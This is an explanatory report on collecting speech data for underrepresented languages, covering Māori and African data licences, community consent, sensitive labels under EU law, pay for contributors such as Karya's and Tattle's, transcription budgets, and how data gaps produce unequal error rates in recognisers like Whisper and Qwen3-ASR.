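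Te Hiku wrote its own terms, the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word that roughly means "guardianship". An organisation gets access to data only if it agrees to respect Māori values, keep to what contributors consented to and pass any benefits back to Māori. For its software tools, Te Hiku runs the models itself and lets approved users send audio to them over the internet. These users agree by contract not to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, or to build their own collections of Māori text or speech. Whoever sends in audio remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Because users of the tools never receive the models, Te Hiku can cut off their access, which a developer can't do once people have downloaded a public model.

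Te Hiku has still allowed some outside use of its data. A researcher from the Cook Islands, where people speak a related language, started from the Māori data and trained a speech recogniser to about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech. But Te Hiku has stopped working with data scientists who, Jones says, "just want access to our data", and has turned down several companies.

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. The audio included 338 hours of Hawaiian and 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. Four people connected with Te Hiku responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Their main questions, as quoted by Willison (2023), were where the Indigenous data came from, who had given access to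 it, and who had granted the right to make something from it and release the result. OpenAI had not said where it found the audio, and it did not respond to Chandran's request for comment for *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (2023).

Their complaint went beyond permission. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* quotes their warning that governments could adapt Whisper to monitor Indigenous groups, and their position that only Māori should sell services in Māori. The position on sales is a claim about justice, based on the earlier effort to stamp out the language. OpenAI would not resolve it by improving the model's accuracy or giving a fuller list of sources.

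Whisper also showed that Te Hiku's licence can bind only those who come to it for data, not a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere on the web. Some of the speakers on those websites may have agreed to publication, and others may not have known about it. Chandran called training on such material without permission "a legal grey area" under copyright law.

### Four sets of terms

The most permissive option for a dataset is CC0, a public-domain dedication from the organisation Creative Commons. The owner gives up copyright as far as the law allows and cannot take it back. Common Voice built its collection on these terms. Two African alternatives draw on Te Hiku's example or share its aims. One is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), whose design was led by Okorie and the lawyer Melissa Omino. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) published the other in *The Esethu Framework*, along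 with a small dataset in isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages.

| Terms | Who may use the data | For what | What users owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anyone | Anything | Nothing |
| Kaitiakitanga | Organisations that accept Te Hiku's conditions | Uses that fit Māori values and the contributors' consent | Benefits go back to Māori |
| NOODL | Anyone | Any purpose, including commercial | Credit and the same licence on adapted versions; users in high-income countries also owe a benefit |
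| Esethu | Anyone for research; businesses by agreement | Research and other non-commercial use; commercial use under a separate contract | Credit and the same licence on adapted versions; businesses pay a fee, which African ones do not |

Under NOODL, the provider of the data decides what the benefit should be, and users in high-income countries must supply it before they start using the data. The benefit can be money, computing power, training or a part in developing the system. Users in developing countries owe no such benefit. They must, however, keep the data within developing nations, according to *NOODL*, a summary by CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre that helped draft the licence. The Esethu licence leaves less to negotiation, requiring that any commercial proceeds fund more speech data in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language.

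NOODL determines who owes a benefit by the user's country, and Esethu mainly by the purpose of the use. A doctoral student in Lisbon would owe a benefit under NOODL, but under Esethu would only have to give credit and keep the same licence. A Chinese AI company would owe a benefit under Esethu but not under NOODL, which does not count China as high-income. Tarkowski, whose analysis the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, criticises this exemption because China has some of the world's largest AI companies.

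Esethu counts a business as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. The second test includes companies that Africans run abroad. But a start-up in Cape Town would pass the first test even if American investors owned most of it, so part of the profit could still leave the continent.

### The arguments for and against open release

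Te Hiku's own history supports open release, since its first recogniser began as an open model from Mozilla. Researchers also need access to a dataset to check a developer's claims about error rates. A student in Nairobi can download CC0 data immediately without a lawyer, whereas a licence that requires a meeting, a contract or a committee decision takes time that small developers often lack. Special licences are also hard to combine. Both NOODL and Esethu require anyone who adapts the data to release the result under the original licence, so a developer who merges a dataset from each may be unable to publish the combined data.

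Speakers can also lose out from restrictions. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, points out that a speech tool on a website is much less useful than the same tool on everybody's phone, and phones run on big companies' systems. Jones expects Te Hiku will eventually have to work with such companies. Volunteers in Taiwan, by contrast, used Common Voice to openly publish 60 hours of speech in eight Indigenous languages because they want to preserve these languages and see voice technology work in them, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla expands volunteer led push for inclusive AI in Taiwanese Indigenous languages*.

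Supporters of restriction argue that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power. An open dataset gives the Nairobi student and a multinational the same rights, but the multinational can combine the data with its own, train a larger model and reach African customers before a local company has raised any money. The local company may then never find a market, even though its community supplied the data. For this reason, *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) proposes different conditions for different users.

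A restrictive licence can also lead to more sharing when a team would otherwise release nothing. Rajab and colleagues describe a project in Namibia's Oshindonga dialect that produced more than 5,000 sentences with English translations. The team did not release them because it could find no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made them.

Little is known about how well such licences work in practice. By April 2026 developers had released only one dataset under NOODL. It contains speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million Kenyans speak, and its contributors chose the licence in workshops. As of 2022, only Te Hiku had used the Kaitiakitanga licence. Enforcement is the obvious weakness, since a village association can't inspect a company's training data or easily sue it abroad. Terms also get lost as people copy datasets from site to site. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026)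 cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets that found the wrong kind of licence listed in over half of cases.

A restrictive licence is therefore weaker when a company can easily do without the data. Whisper's 1,381 hours show that a large developer may find plenty of ordinary speech elsewhere. Carefully checked transcripts, recordings of elders and speech in a language with almost nothing online are harder to replace, so they give a community bargaining power.

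Communities can at least label material that is already public. Kukutai describes digital labels that show where an item came from and what its community expects of users. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have put them on recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Nobody can enforce the labels, but a researcher who reads them can't claim to be unaware of the community's wishes.

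### Who may speak for a community

Te Hiku has a stronger claim than most organisations to act for Māori speakers, because tribes founded it and thousands of people gave it their recordings. Not everyone accepts that claim, however. When Te Hiku accused the translation company Lionbridge of digital colonisation, Taiuru replied that no single person or tribe owns the Māori language. He praised Te Hiku's work but saw a conflict of interest, because it was competing with Lionbridge to digitise the language. He also thought normalising Māori meant sharing it, and New Zealand had made it an official language and spent public money to get everyone to use it.

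Taiuru does not defend big technology companies, and told Chandran in 2023 that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data would "simply be re-colonised". He also objects to machine recognition and translation of the Māori language by anyone, including Māori people, and cites traditional stories about the danger of capturing a voice. Someone can therefore agree that Māori should control Māori data but deny that a particular Māori organisation has the authority to license it, or that anyone should build the system.

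Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist who worked on a synthetic Māori voice, decided not to release the model publicly. He is discussing its guardianship with the three tribes connected to the project, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, because he thinks it "needs to sit with them" rather than with his university. A claim to control one voice model can be easier to defend than a broader claim, because the tribes would not need to speak for everyone who uses the language.

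A community's authority over its own members is harder to justify than its authority to refuse outsiders. One of the Māori data sovereignty principles states that "in some contexts, collective Māori rights will prevail over those of individuals." If a young speaker wants to give her recordings to Common Voice and her tribe objects, a rule that requires both individual and community consent lets the tribe stop her. This may be right for a sacred story she heard from her grandfather, but it is much less convincing when she is reading an encyclopedia sentence about trains. Community leaders may also be older or more conservative than the people they speak for, and a queer member may have good reason not to trust them with her data.

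Many underrepresented communities, such as transgender people or people who go online only by phone, have no governing institution that could be asked for consent. Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation, turns to contributors instead. It brought together 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, to write Hindi test prompts about hate and sexual crimes. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) observed how Tattle then had to work out whose views should shape the dataset, what rights contributors keep and what its own role as custodian should be. Contributors have a natural claim to decide what happens to their own work, but they cannot consent on behalf of every woman who faces abuse in Hindi.

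No single signatory can settle who has the authority to consent for a community. A developer can approach several organisations, as with recruitment. It can also publish which ones agreed and which refused, and limit each permission to a stated use and period, so that a mistake about who had authority does less damage.

### Labels that reveal gaps and expose people

Labels such as those for ethnicity, health or sexuality can reveal gaps, but they can also expose people. Sheppard and colleagues worry that recordings labelled as queer could be used to train software that claims to detect queer people by their voices. Still, even a few labels can reveal a problem. One earlier study of Common Voice found that every recogniser it tested did worse for speakers who had chosen "other" as their gender, but the samples of 8 to 86 people, depending on the language, were too small to establish the size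 of the gap.

Data about Māori has been used both by colonial officials and by Māori themselves. After the land wars of the nineteenth century, officials counted tribes to track the success of assimilation. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tribes used Māori vaccination rates to decide which neighbourhoods to visit.

Contributors to small datasets are especially easy to identify, even without names. The isiXhosa collection gives the age range, gender, education and location of each of its eight speakers. Only one was as old as forty, so anyone who knows that a forty-year-old neighbour took part can pick out that neighbour's voice. Rajab and colleagues also asked about disabilities but do not list them among the released details. Developers can reduce the risk by publishing broader categories, storing labels separately from the recordings or releasing only error rates for each group, but all of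 these make it harder for outsiders to check the results or combine small samples.

The EU's GDPR bans processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religious belief, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Age, sex and accent are not on the list. But an accent can suggest ethnic origin, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban also covers data from which someone could infer sensitive facts.

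The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created a further exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, use sensitive data to find and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit and document access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

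In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening this exception as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The proposal replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" and extended the exception to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them. For speech recognition, the extension to other systems matters more than the removal of "strictly". An ordinary dictation app is not high-risk, so under the 2024 wording its developer needs explicit consent or another basis in the GDPR before it can record users' ethnicity and compare error rates across ethnic groups. Both wordings forbid a company to pass the data on, so it could not use the exception to publish a labelled test set and would normally still have to ask each speaker for explicit consent.

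## What contributors are paid and how payment changes the sample

People who accept a project's terms still have to decide whether contributing is worth their time, which depends partly on the pay. Developers may offer nothing, a fee per item, an hourly wage, a share of later sales or a grant to a community organisation. The choice affects the sample as well as the budget, because each option attracts different people and rewards different behaviour.

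### Unpaid work, piece rates and hourly wages

Unpaid projects such as Common Voice attract people who have spare time and care about the project, and lose people who would have to give up paid work to take part. *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (2020) cites research in which volunteers were often as reliable as paid workers, though slower and more likely to leave a task unfinished. *Quizz* (2015) compared unpaid quiz users with workers hired at 5 cents a question or $5 to $15 an hour. Unpaid users who did badly tended to give up, while paid workers kept submitting poor answers. This dropout is useful when every question has a right answer, but in a speech collection it could remove slow readers, whose voices are also needed to train the recogniser.

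Contributors paid per item can work at their own pace, but their hourly earnings depend on their speed. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a collection of speech in Nigerian languages, paid each speaker $15 for about 250 sentences, or 6 cents a sentence. A speaker who needs half a minute per sentence earns about $7 an hour, and one who needs a minute earns $3.60. Transcription can pay far less. According to *CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY* (2021), one cent per recording was typical on the crowdwork platform Toloka. Piece rates therefore favour fluent readers with a good phone and a quiet room, especially if the developer pays only for accepted work.

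Hourly pay does not penalize slow workers, but the developer has to trust or monitor their hours. It also does not guarantee a broad sample. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a test set of African speech that mixes languages, paid transcribers $10 to $50 an hour, above local market rates, but all of them were college-educated and aged 18 to 35. The speakers came from existing YouTube videos and podcasts, so the wage did not affect who was sampled.

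Rates also vary by country for identical work. *Don't Rule Out Monolingual Speakers* (2021) paid people $1.20 an hour in India and $12 in the United States to describe images and short animations. The Indian rate was above Delhi's minimum wage of about $1, so pay above the local minimum wage can still be a tenth of what workers elsewhere get.

Studies disagree about whether higher pay improves data quality. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) lists studies in which quality rose with pay, rose and then fell, or stayed the same. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) randomly assigned 800 workers to four payment schemes for a spot-the-difference task and found that higher pay alone improved their work. In a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), the lowest rate workers would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. One worker warned that extremely high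 pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

When raters are asked for opinions, the greater danger is that they say what they think the developer wants. Munir and colleagues found this among workers with insecure incomes, who risk a financial penalty if they disagree. A developer could therefore recruit a diverse group of raters and still get uniform ratings.

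### What Tattle's contributors said about money

Tattle, an Indian organisation, brought 23 people together to write Hindi safety prompts and wanted to pay them as experts. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that everyone received 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the industry rate in India. The work was done in six 90-minute online workshops, so participants earned 1,800 rupees per workshop.

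Tattle set the rate low enough to pay more contributors than eventually came, and it divided the leftover money among those who did, as another 932 rupees per workshop. Someone who attended all six workshops would have earned 16,392 rupees, or about $184. Even if all 23 had done so, their pay would have totaled about $4,200, or roughly $2 for each of the 2,000 prompts in the commission.

Paying for time suited the work because some contributors were uncomfortable with shared online documents but could describe hate crimes or stereotypes they knew about, while others turned the discussion into prompts. Under payment per prompt, those who described what they knew would have earned nothing for it. On an earlier project, in which contributors labelled about 8,000 tweets, Tattle had paid per task so that people could take as long as they liked. The contributors the researchers interviewed had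 no strong preference between the two methods.

Most of the contributors interviewed were satisfied with the pay and said they had joined mainly because of the project's goals. One, an assistant professor at an engineering college, called the money "more like an extra for me, like a gift or a prize", and added that they were privileged not to depend on it. But a past contributor, an author and technology policy consultant, had declined to join because the pay was too low. Interviews with people who took part will understate how much money matters, since most of those who found the rate unacceptable didn't take part. The same rate also means different things to a salaried academic and a freelancer who gives up other work.

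Tattle's funder, the AI industry consortium MLCommons, accepted the proposal only as a pilot, and Tattle concluded that it was unlikely to get funding for larger datasets on these terms. An experienced data worker who had founded her own firm told the researchers that new companies quote very low prices to win contracts. A developer who pays well may therefore get a better but smaller sample, or lose the contract.

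For a separate list of abusive words, Tattle paid four feminist media organisations, whose staff and associates supplied and labelled the entries. Meta has funded organisations on a larger scale. According to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's grants supported a group of African universities and data organisations, and a Mozilla fund that helped more than 170 new language communities join Common Voice. An organisation can use such money to recruit people whom an individual fee would not reach, by providing phones and personal help, but it can also keep the money. A developer who wants to know what contributors earned has to ask for that information in the agreement.

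### Karya's wages and royalties

Karya, a Bengaluru non-profit, pays low-income Indians to produce data on their phones and sells it to companies such as Google and Microsoft. People who read sentences aloud earn about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. More complex language work pays $10 and the most technical tasks up to $25, NDTV reported in February 2026.

In *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), Chopra, Karya's chief executive, says that if a client pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If a second client buys the same dataset for $100, the workers get the full $100 as royalties.

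Karya's royalties have been small. When a TIME reporter visited in 2023, it had distributed $116,000 to about 4,000 workers, an average of $29, and none of the workers he met had received any. Someone who needs money this week cannot rely on a sale that may never happen, so royalties probably do less than wages to attract poor contributors. They also conflict with open release, since few companies will buy a dataset they can download for free. Royalties, like licences that require users to return a benefit, bring in nothing if companies can do without the data.

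Karya's hourly wages are good, but its workers don't get enough work to live on. The villagers whom TIME met had each completed all 1,287 tasks available to them, which took about six hours and earned each of them just under $50, including bonuses for accuracy. By July 2026, Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 workers, an average of about $22 each. Karya intends the work only to supplement people's incomes. In 2023 it capped lifetime earnings at $1,500, though none of its 30,000 workers had reached the cap then, and at least one has since earned more. Limiting how much each person can do also improves a speech dataset, because the recordings come from more voices.

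Good pay alone does not ensure that a project recruits the people it wants. In an early pilot, Karya offered work through village WhatsApp groups in the middle of the day to the first 100 people to respond. All 100 were men, and most had the same surname, because one man saw the message and called his relatives. Karya now gives access codes to local non-profits, which choose people by income and other criteria, and it aims for at least 60% women. The share was 58.1% in January 2026, according to Karya's *End of The Year 2025*. But the average worker is in her early twenties and stayed in school until about 17 or 18, so older people and those with little schooling may still be scarce.

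Where and when people can work also affects who takes up the work. Karya reports that in a randomised trial with 1,670 households in West Bengal, women were three times as likely to take up a job if it was flexible and home-based.

Kalika Bali, a linguist at Microsoft Research, told TIME that data from Karya typically had an error rate below 1%, and she credited the high wages. She is also an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board, and Karya checks recordings before it pays the bonus, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the pay.

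### Two kinds of data work in Kenya

*AfriVoices-KE*, the collection of speech in five Kenyan languages, paid speakers 2,000 shillings (about $16) for each hour of accepted recordings. The average contributor supplied 39 minutes and earned about $10. More than half were students or unemployed, about a quarter were self-employed, and 9% worked for an employer. The organisers set quotas of 50% women and at least 15% from each age band, but struggled to find enough people over fifty and, in some areas, enough women.

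Payment also put some people off. Many were uncomfortable giving the identity and phone numbers needed to pay them, and many had expected cash as soon as they finished recording. Contributors also lost pay when checkers rejected their recordings. Checkers rejected 6% to 17% of the spontaneous speech, depending on the language, and background noise accounted for about 30% of all rejections. A speaker in a crowded home could therefore work as long as someone in a quiet one and earn less.

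Many other Kenyans label data for a living. They often earn only a few dollars a day, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for a labelling company, then worked a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. TIME reported in 2023 that some workers at Sama, an outsourcing company that labelled text for ChatGPT, earned less than $2 an hour and said the material had traumatised them. Asked about low wages by the BBC in 2018, Sama's founder said that higher pay could disrupt local economies. Many data workers have since dismissed this as a convenient excuse.

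Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members and help them tell their stories. For *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, Cockerell (2025) interviewed another organiser, a former content moderator who is trying to form a union of digital workers.

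Speakers usually receive the $16 once, for about an hour of speech, so the rate is less generous than it looks next to these wages. Labellers have to live on their pay month after month and can't easily refuse distressing material. People with better options leave such jobs, so the remaining raters are a poor sample of Kenyan opinion, even though all of them are Kenyan.

### A budget for 100 hours of transcribed speech

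Suppose a developer wants 100 hours of spontaneous speech and pays everyone by the hour, at either Karya's basic $5 or Tattle's $13.50. Each accepted hour takes a speaker 2.5 hours, because she also chooses prompts, re-records mistakes and has some recordings rejected. Checking each accepted hour takes another two, one to listen to the recording and one to compare it with the transcript. Transcribing it takes six, the upper end of the usual range for English in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025).

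| Task | Hours of work | Cost at $5 an hour | Cost at $13.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 250 | $1,250 | $3,375 |
| Checking | 200 | $1,000 | $2,700 |
| Transcription | 600 | $3,000 | $8,100 |
| Total | 1,050 | $5,250 | $14,175 |

Transcribers receive more than half of the money, and far more than that for many underrepresented languages. Diarra and colleagues followed ten people for a month as they corrected machine transcripts of Bambara, a language of Mali. Each hour of audio took 36 hours of work, or 30 under supervision in an office with reliable power. All the survey respondents had university degrees, but most had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French. At 36 hours of work per hour of audio, the budget for 100 hours of audio rises to $20,250 at the lower wage and $54,675 at the higher one. The $14,175 that pays for 100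 hours in the table at the higher wage would pay for about 26 hours of Bambara.

This is also why a rate "per hour" needs explaining. *AfriVoices-KE* paid transcribers 5,000 shillings ($38) per hour but did not say whether that meant an hour of work or an hour of audio. If it meant audio, a transcriber who needed six hours to transcribe each hour of audio would earn about $6.40 an hour, and one who needed thirty would earn about $1.30.

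The table leaves out the cost of recruitment, which depends on the number of speakers. *AfriVoices-KE* paid some coordinators 700 shillings, or about $5.40, for each person who signed up and completed an hour of accepted speech. If the developer paid that fee for every speaker, plus half an hour's wages each to the speaker and a staff member for going through the consent form and setting up the app, each new speaker would cost $10.40 at the lower wage and $18.90 at the higher one.

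| Speakers | Speech from each | Recruitment at $5 an hour | Total at $5 an hour | Recruitment at $13.50 an hour | Total at $13.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 hours | $208 | $5,458 | $378 | $14,553 |
| 100 | 1 hour | $1,040 | $6,290 | $1,890 | $16,065 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | $10,400 | $15,650 | $18,900 | $33,075 |

Going from 20 speakers to 100 adds only 10% to 15% to the total cost, but going from 100 to 1,000 more than doubles it. A developer who looks only at the cost per hour will therefore prefer a few speakers who each record a lot, and needs to limit how much each person can record. The real costs would be higher, because the budget leaves out management, software, travel and phones. Speakers from remote or distrustful communities will also cost more each than students, who are the easiest to find.

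### Does payment corrupt voluntary contribution?

The best-known version of this worry is the British social researcher Richard Titmuss's 1970 argument that paying blood donors discourages people who give out of generosity and attracts people with a reason to hide an illness. In speech data collection, payment might similarly make volunteers feel like badly paid workers and attract people who record under several names or let a friend read for them. *AfriVoices-KE* had to tell its contributors not to use stand-ins.

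The evidence supports the concern about careless work more than the concern about lost goodwill. Paid workers in the quiz experiment carried on when they should have stopped, but Tattle's contributors were paid and still cared about online abuse. Purpose can apparently motivate paid workers too. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), American workers paid to mark cells in images did slightly better when given a meaningful reason for the task, although Indian workers did not.

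None of these studies followed a volunteer project before and after it began to pay, which would best show the effect of payment. A language community that has recorded for years out of loyalty might well resent newcomers who are paid $16 an hour. It would be safer to start by paying for things volunteers lack, such as data plans, childcare or travel, or for transcription and checking, which few people do for pleasure.

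### Is unpaid contribution by poor communities exploitation?

Underpaying contributors is arguably exploitation, because the company saves on wages and sells the product while people who can least afford it bear the cost. Their agreement is a weak defence, because people with few options may accept unfair terms that still leave them better off. One of Tattle's contributors was willing to let social media platforms use the dataset for free if it helped women and queer people even slightly. The same contributor called this unfair, but "the reality that we've always lived in".

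Unpaid work is not necessarily exploitative. The people who read Māori phrases for Te Hiku Media were helping to revive their own language, and the organisation promised to act as guardian of their recordings. Paid work can also be exploitative, as the case of the Kenyan labellers shows. Whether contributors are paid matters less than who profits, who controls the data and whether the developer could afford to pay. A village association can easily justify not paying the elders it records for its own dictionary, but a company that used the same recordings in a commercial product would find it much harder.

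Unpaid work also makes the model worse, because the people who cannot afford to volunteer are often the ones missing from the data. If a developer offers everyone a fair rate, those who need the money can afford to take part, and those who don't can treat it as a gift, as Tattle's assistant professor did.

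## How missing groups become model errors, and when more data fixes them

Recruitment and pay determine whose recordings a developer has, and training can turn the gaps into errors even if nobody intends it. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error, which weights each group's error by its share of the data.

Suppose a minority supplies 1% of the recordings, and an adjustment to the model's weights would lower everyone else's error by 0.1 percentage points but raise the minority's by 5. The average error changes by 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 5, or about −0.05 points, so training favours the adjustment. If the minority had supplied 10% of the recordings, the same adjustment would have raised the average error by 0.41 points, and training would have moved the weights the other way.

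Such conflicts arise mainly when a model is too small or too rigid to fit both groups. A large model can often learn that the same vowel belongs to one word in a Glasgow accent and a different word in a Sydney accent. But it needs enough examples of the rarer pattern, and 1% of the data may not contain enough.

### How quickly errors fall as a group supplies more data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a rule for how a group's error depends on the amount of training data:

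group error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce. Data from anyone can reduce the second term, which might include mistakes about common English words. The constants σ² and τ² set the size of these two parts, while p and q set how quickly they shrink. The last term, δ, is the error that would remain however much data the developer collected.

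If σ² = 2 and p = 0.5, the first term is 2/√1,000, or 0.063, with 1,000 examples from the group. With 4,000 examples, it halves to 0.032. If δ is 0.05 and the second term stays at about 0.01, the group's total error falls from 12.3% to 9.2%, a reduction of only a quarter. Halving the first term again would take 16,000 examples and bring the total to 7.6%. No amount of data would bring the total below 5%, because δ does not change.

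The first examples from a group reduce its error the most, so even a developer who cares only about average error has a reason to collect extra data from small groups. To best divide a fixed number of examples between equally difficult groups, Rolf and colleagues raise each group's share of the population to the power 1/(1 + p), then scale the results to add up to 100%. With p = 0.5, a group that is 1% of the population should supply about 4.5% of the data.

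In practice, p is often much lower than 0.5. Rolf and colleagues fitted the rule to five datasets, none of them speech, and p came close to 0.5 only for photographs of animals and vehicles. For pictures of skin lesions, it was 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over and 0.13 for younger patients. Halving the first term takes four times as much data at p = 0.5, but 32 times as much at p = 0.2.

The estimates are also unstable. In one experiment, the researchers applied the rule to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, to choose the best mix for the next 40,000. Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. A small pilot can show that a group's error is still falling, but it is a poor basis for an exact quota.

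### When the problem is not a shortage of data

More recordings help only if a shortage of recordings causes the errors. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into three parts. To understand them, imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size:

- Variance is the error that arises because the models disagree with one another. It is large when each sample contains too few members of the group.
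- Bias is the error that remains in the models' typical answer, compared with the best answer anyone could give from the same input. In this technical sense it has nothing to do with prejudice. It means that the chosen kind of model does not suit the group.
- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the input lacks information it would need.

A group's error is the sum of its variance, bias and noise, so the difference between two groups' errors (the group error gap) is the sum of their differences in each. More data reduces variance, while noise and any bias that remains make up δ in Rolf's rule.

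This split assumes that the labels are right. Rolf and colleagues point out that if labellers systematically misrepresent a group, a developer who collects more of the same labels is pursuing the wrong goal. The table adds systematic mislabelling as a fourth cause. Its examples of bias and noise draw on *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies.

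| Cause | Example in speech recognition | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The training data has five speakers of a dialect, and the model learns their personal habits | More speakers of the dialect |
| Bias | The software assumes that a long pause means the speaker has finished, and cuts off people who pause mid-sentence | A different model or design |
| Noise | Telephone compression degrades women's voices more than men's | Better audio or other extra information |
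| Wrong labels | Transcribers replace dialect words with standard ones | Corrections by people who know the dialect |

Variance is the easiest of these to check. The developer trains on increasingly large random subsets of the existing data and sees whether the group's error is still falling at the largest sizes. Noise is difficult to measure directly, but it is the same for every model that uses the same input, so if a more flexible model does much better for the group on the same data, the first model was part of the problem. Wrong labels can go unnoticed the longest. If the test transcripts contain the same mistakes as the training transcripts, the measured error falls as the model learns to repeat them.

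Chen and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the researchers estimated that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Recording more detailed job categories might therefore help more than adding more people.

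They found a different pattern when they predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. Errors were larger for books by women, and the results suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could eliminate the gap. In a third test, which predicted deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate even though they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 71%. A developer therefore can't tell which groups a model serves badly just by counting how many people from each group are in the data.

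### Different test sets reveal different gaps

Finding the badly served groups requires a test set that includes them and labels them. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, ran nine speech recognisers on about 43,000 recordings from two English test sets. In Common Voice 24, volunteers from many countries read varied sentences. In Fair-Speech, people in the United States all spoke from the same set of prompts. These are the word error rates for five of the recognisers, three sizes of OpenAI's Whisper and two of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR:

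| Recogniser | Common Voice, women | Common Voice, men | Fair-Speech, women | Fair-Speech, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 18.3% | 17.5% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Whisper medium | 13.7% | 13.0% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 11.0% | 10.6% | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 6.8% |

The gender gap in error rates almost vanishes on Common Voice, but on Fair-Speech men's error rates are up to 2.4 times women's. Ginjala and colleagues think the likely reason is that Fair-Speech speakers share the same prompts. This prevents differences in what people say from hiding the effect of differences in their voices.

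The gender gap may also partly reflect the ethnic make-up of the groups. All nine recognisers had their highest error rate for Black speakers. Most had higher error rates for native English speakers than for people with other first languages, which the researchers attribute to the high proportion of Black and Native American speakers in the first group. If Black speakers also make up a larger share of the men than of the women, ethnicity would explain part of the gender gap. Separate error rates for men and women within each ethnic group would show whether it does, provided each group had enough speakers.

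The two test sets also support opposite conclusions about larger models. On Fair-Speech, moving from Whisper small to large-v3 cut the error rate for Black speakers from 18.6% to 10.2%. The rate for Asian speakers, the lowest of any ethnic group, fell from 4.6% to 3.3%. The ratio of the two rates therefore fell from 4.0 to 3.1.

On Common Voice, the ratio of the worst accent's error rate to the best accent's rose from 3.2 to 5.3 as model size increased. The Canadian error rate fell from 6.3% to 3.6%. The Indian error rate fell to 13.2% with the medium model but rose to 19.0% with the large one. About half of the large model's errors on Indian accents were words the speakers had not said. For example, it transcribed a sentence about an unpopular officer as "the 1st day of the" repeated over and over.

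Common Voice does not label ethnicity and Fair-Speech does not label accent, so a developer who used only one of them would miss what was found with the other. Common Voice's volunteers are mostly young and male, so a recogniser's average score on the dataset is weak evidence of how well it works for older women.

A ratio can mislead as well. Wav2Vec2, an older recogniser, had the smallest ethnicity ratio of the nine, 1.6, but its error rate was 26% for white speakers and 42% for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had a ratio of 3.0, but its error rate for Black speakers was 8.5%. A Black user would be better off with Qwen3-ASR, so developers should publish each group's error rate and not only the ratio.

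Even the ranking of accents can change from one test to another. When Lee and colleagues tested a recogniser on sentences read aloud, Scottish speakers had the lowest error rate, though the test used very little speech. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested twelve recognisers on unscripted, role-played customer calls in fourteen accents, with at least eight hours of speech for each accent. The Scottish error rate averaged 14.1%, the third highest, compared with 6.2% for Australians. Lee and colleagues' recogniser was trained on different data from these twelve, so the type of speech explains only part of the change.

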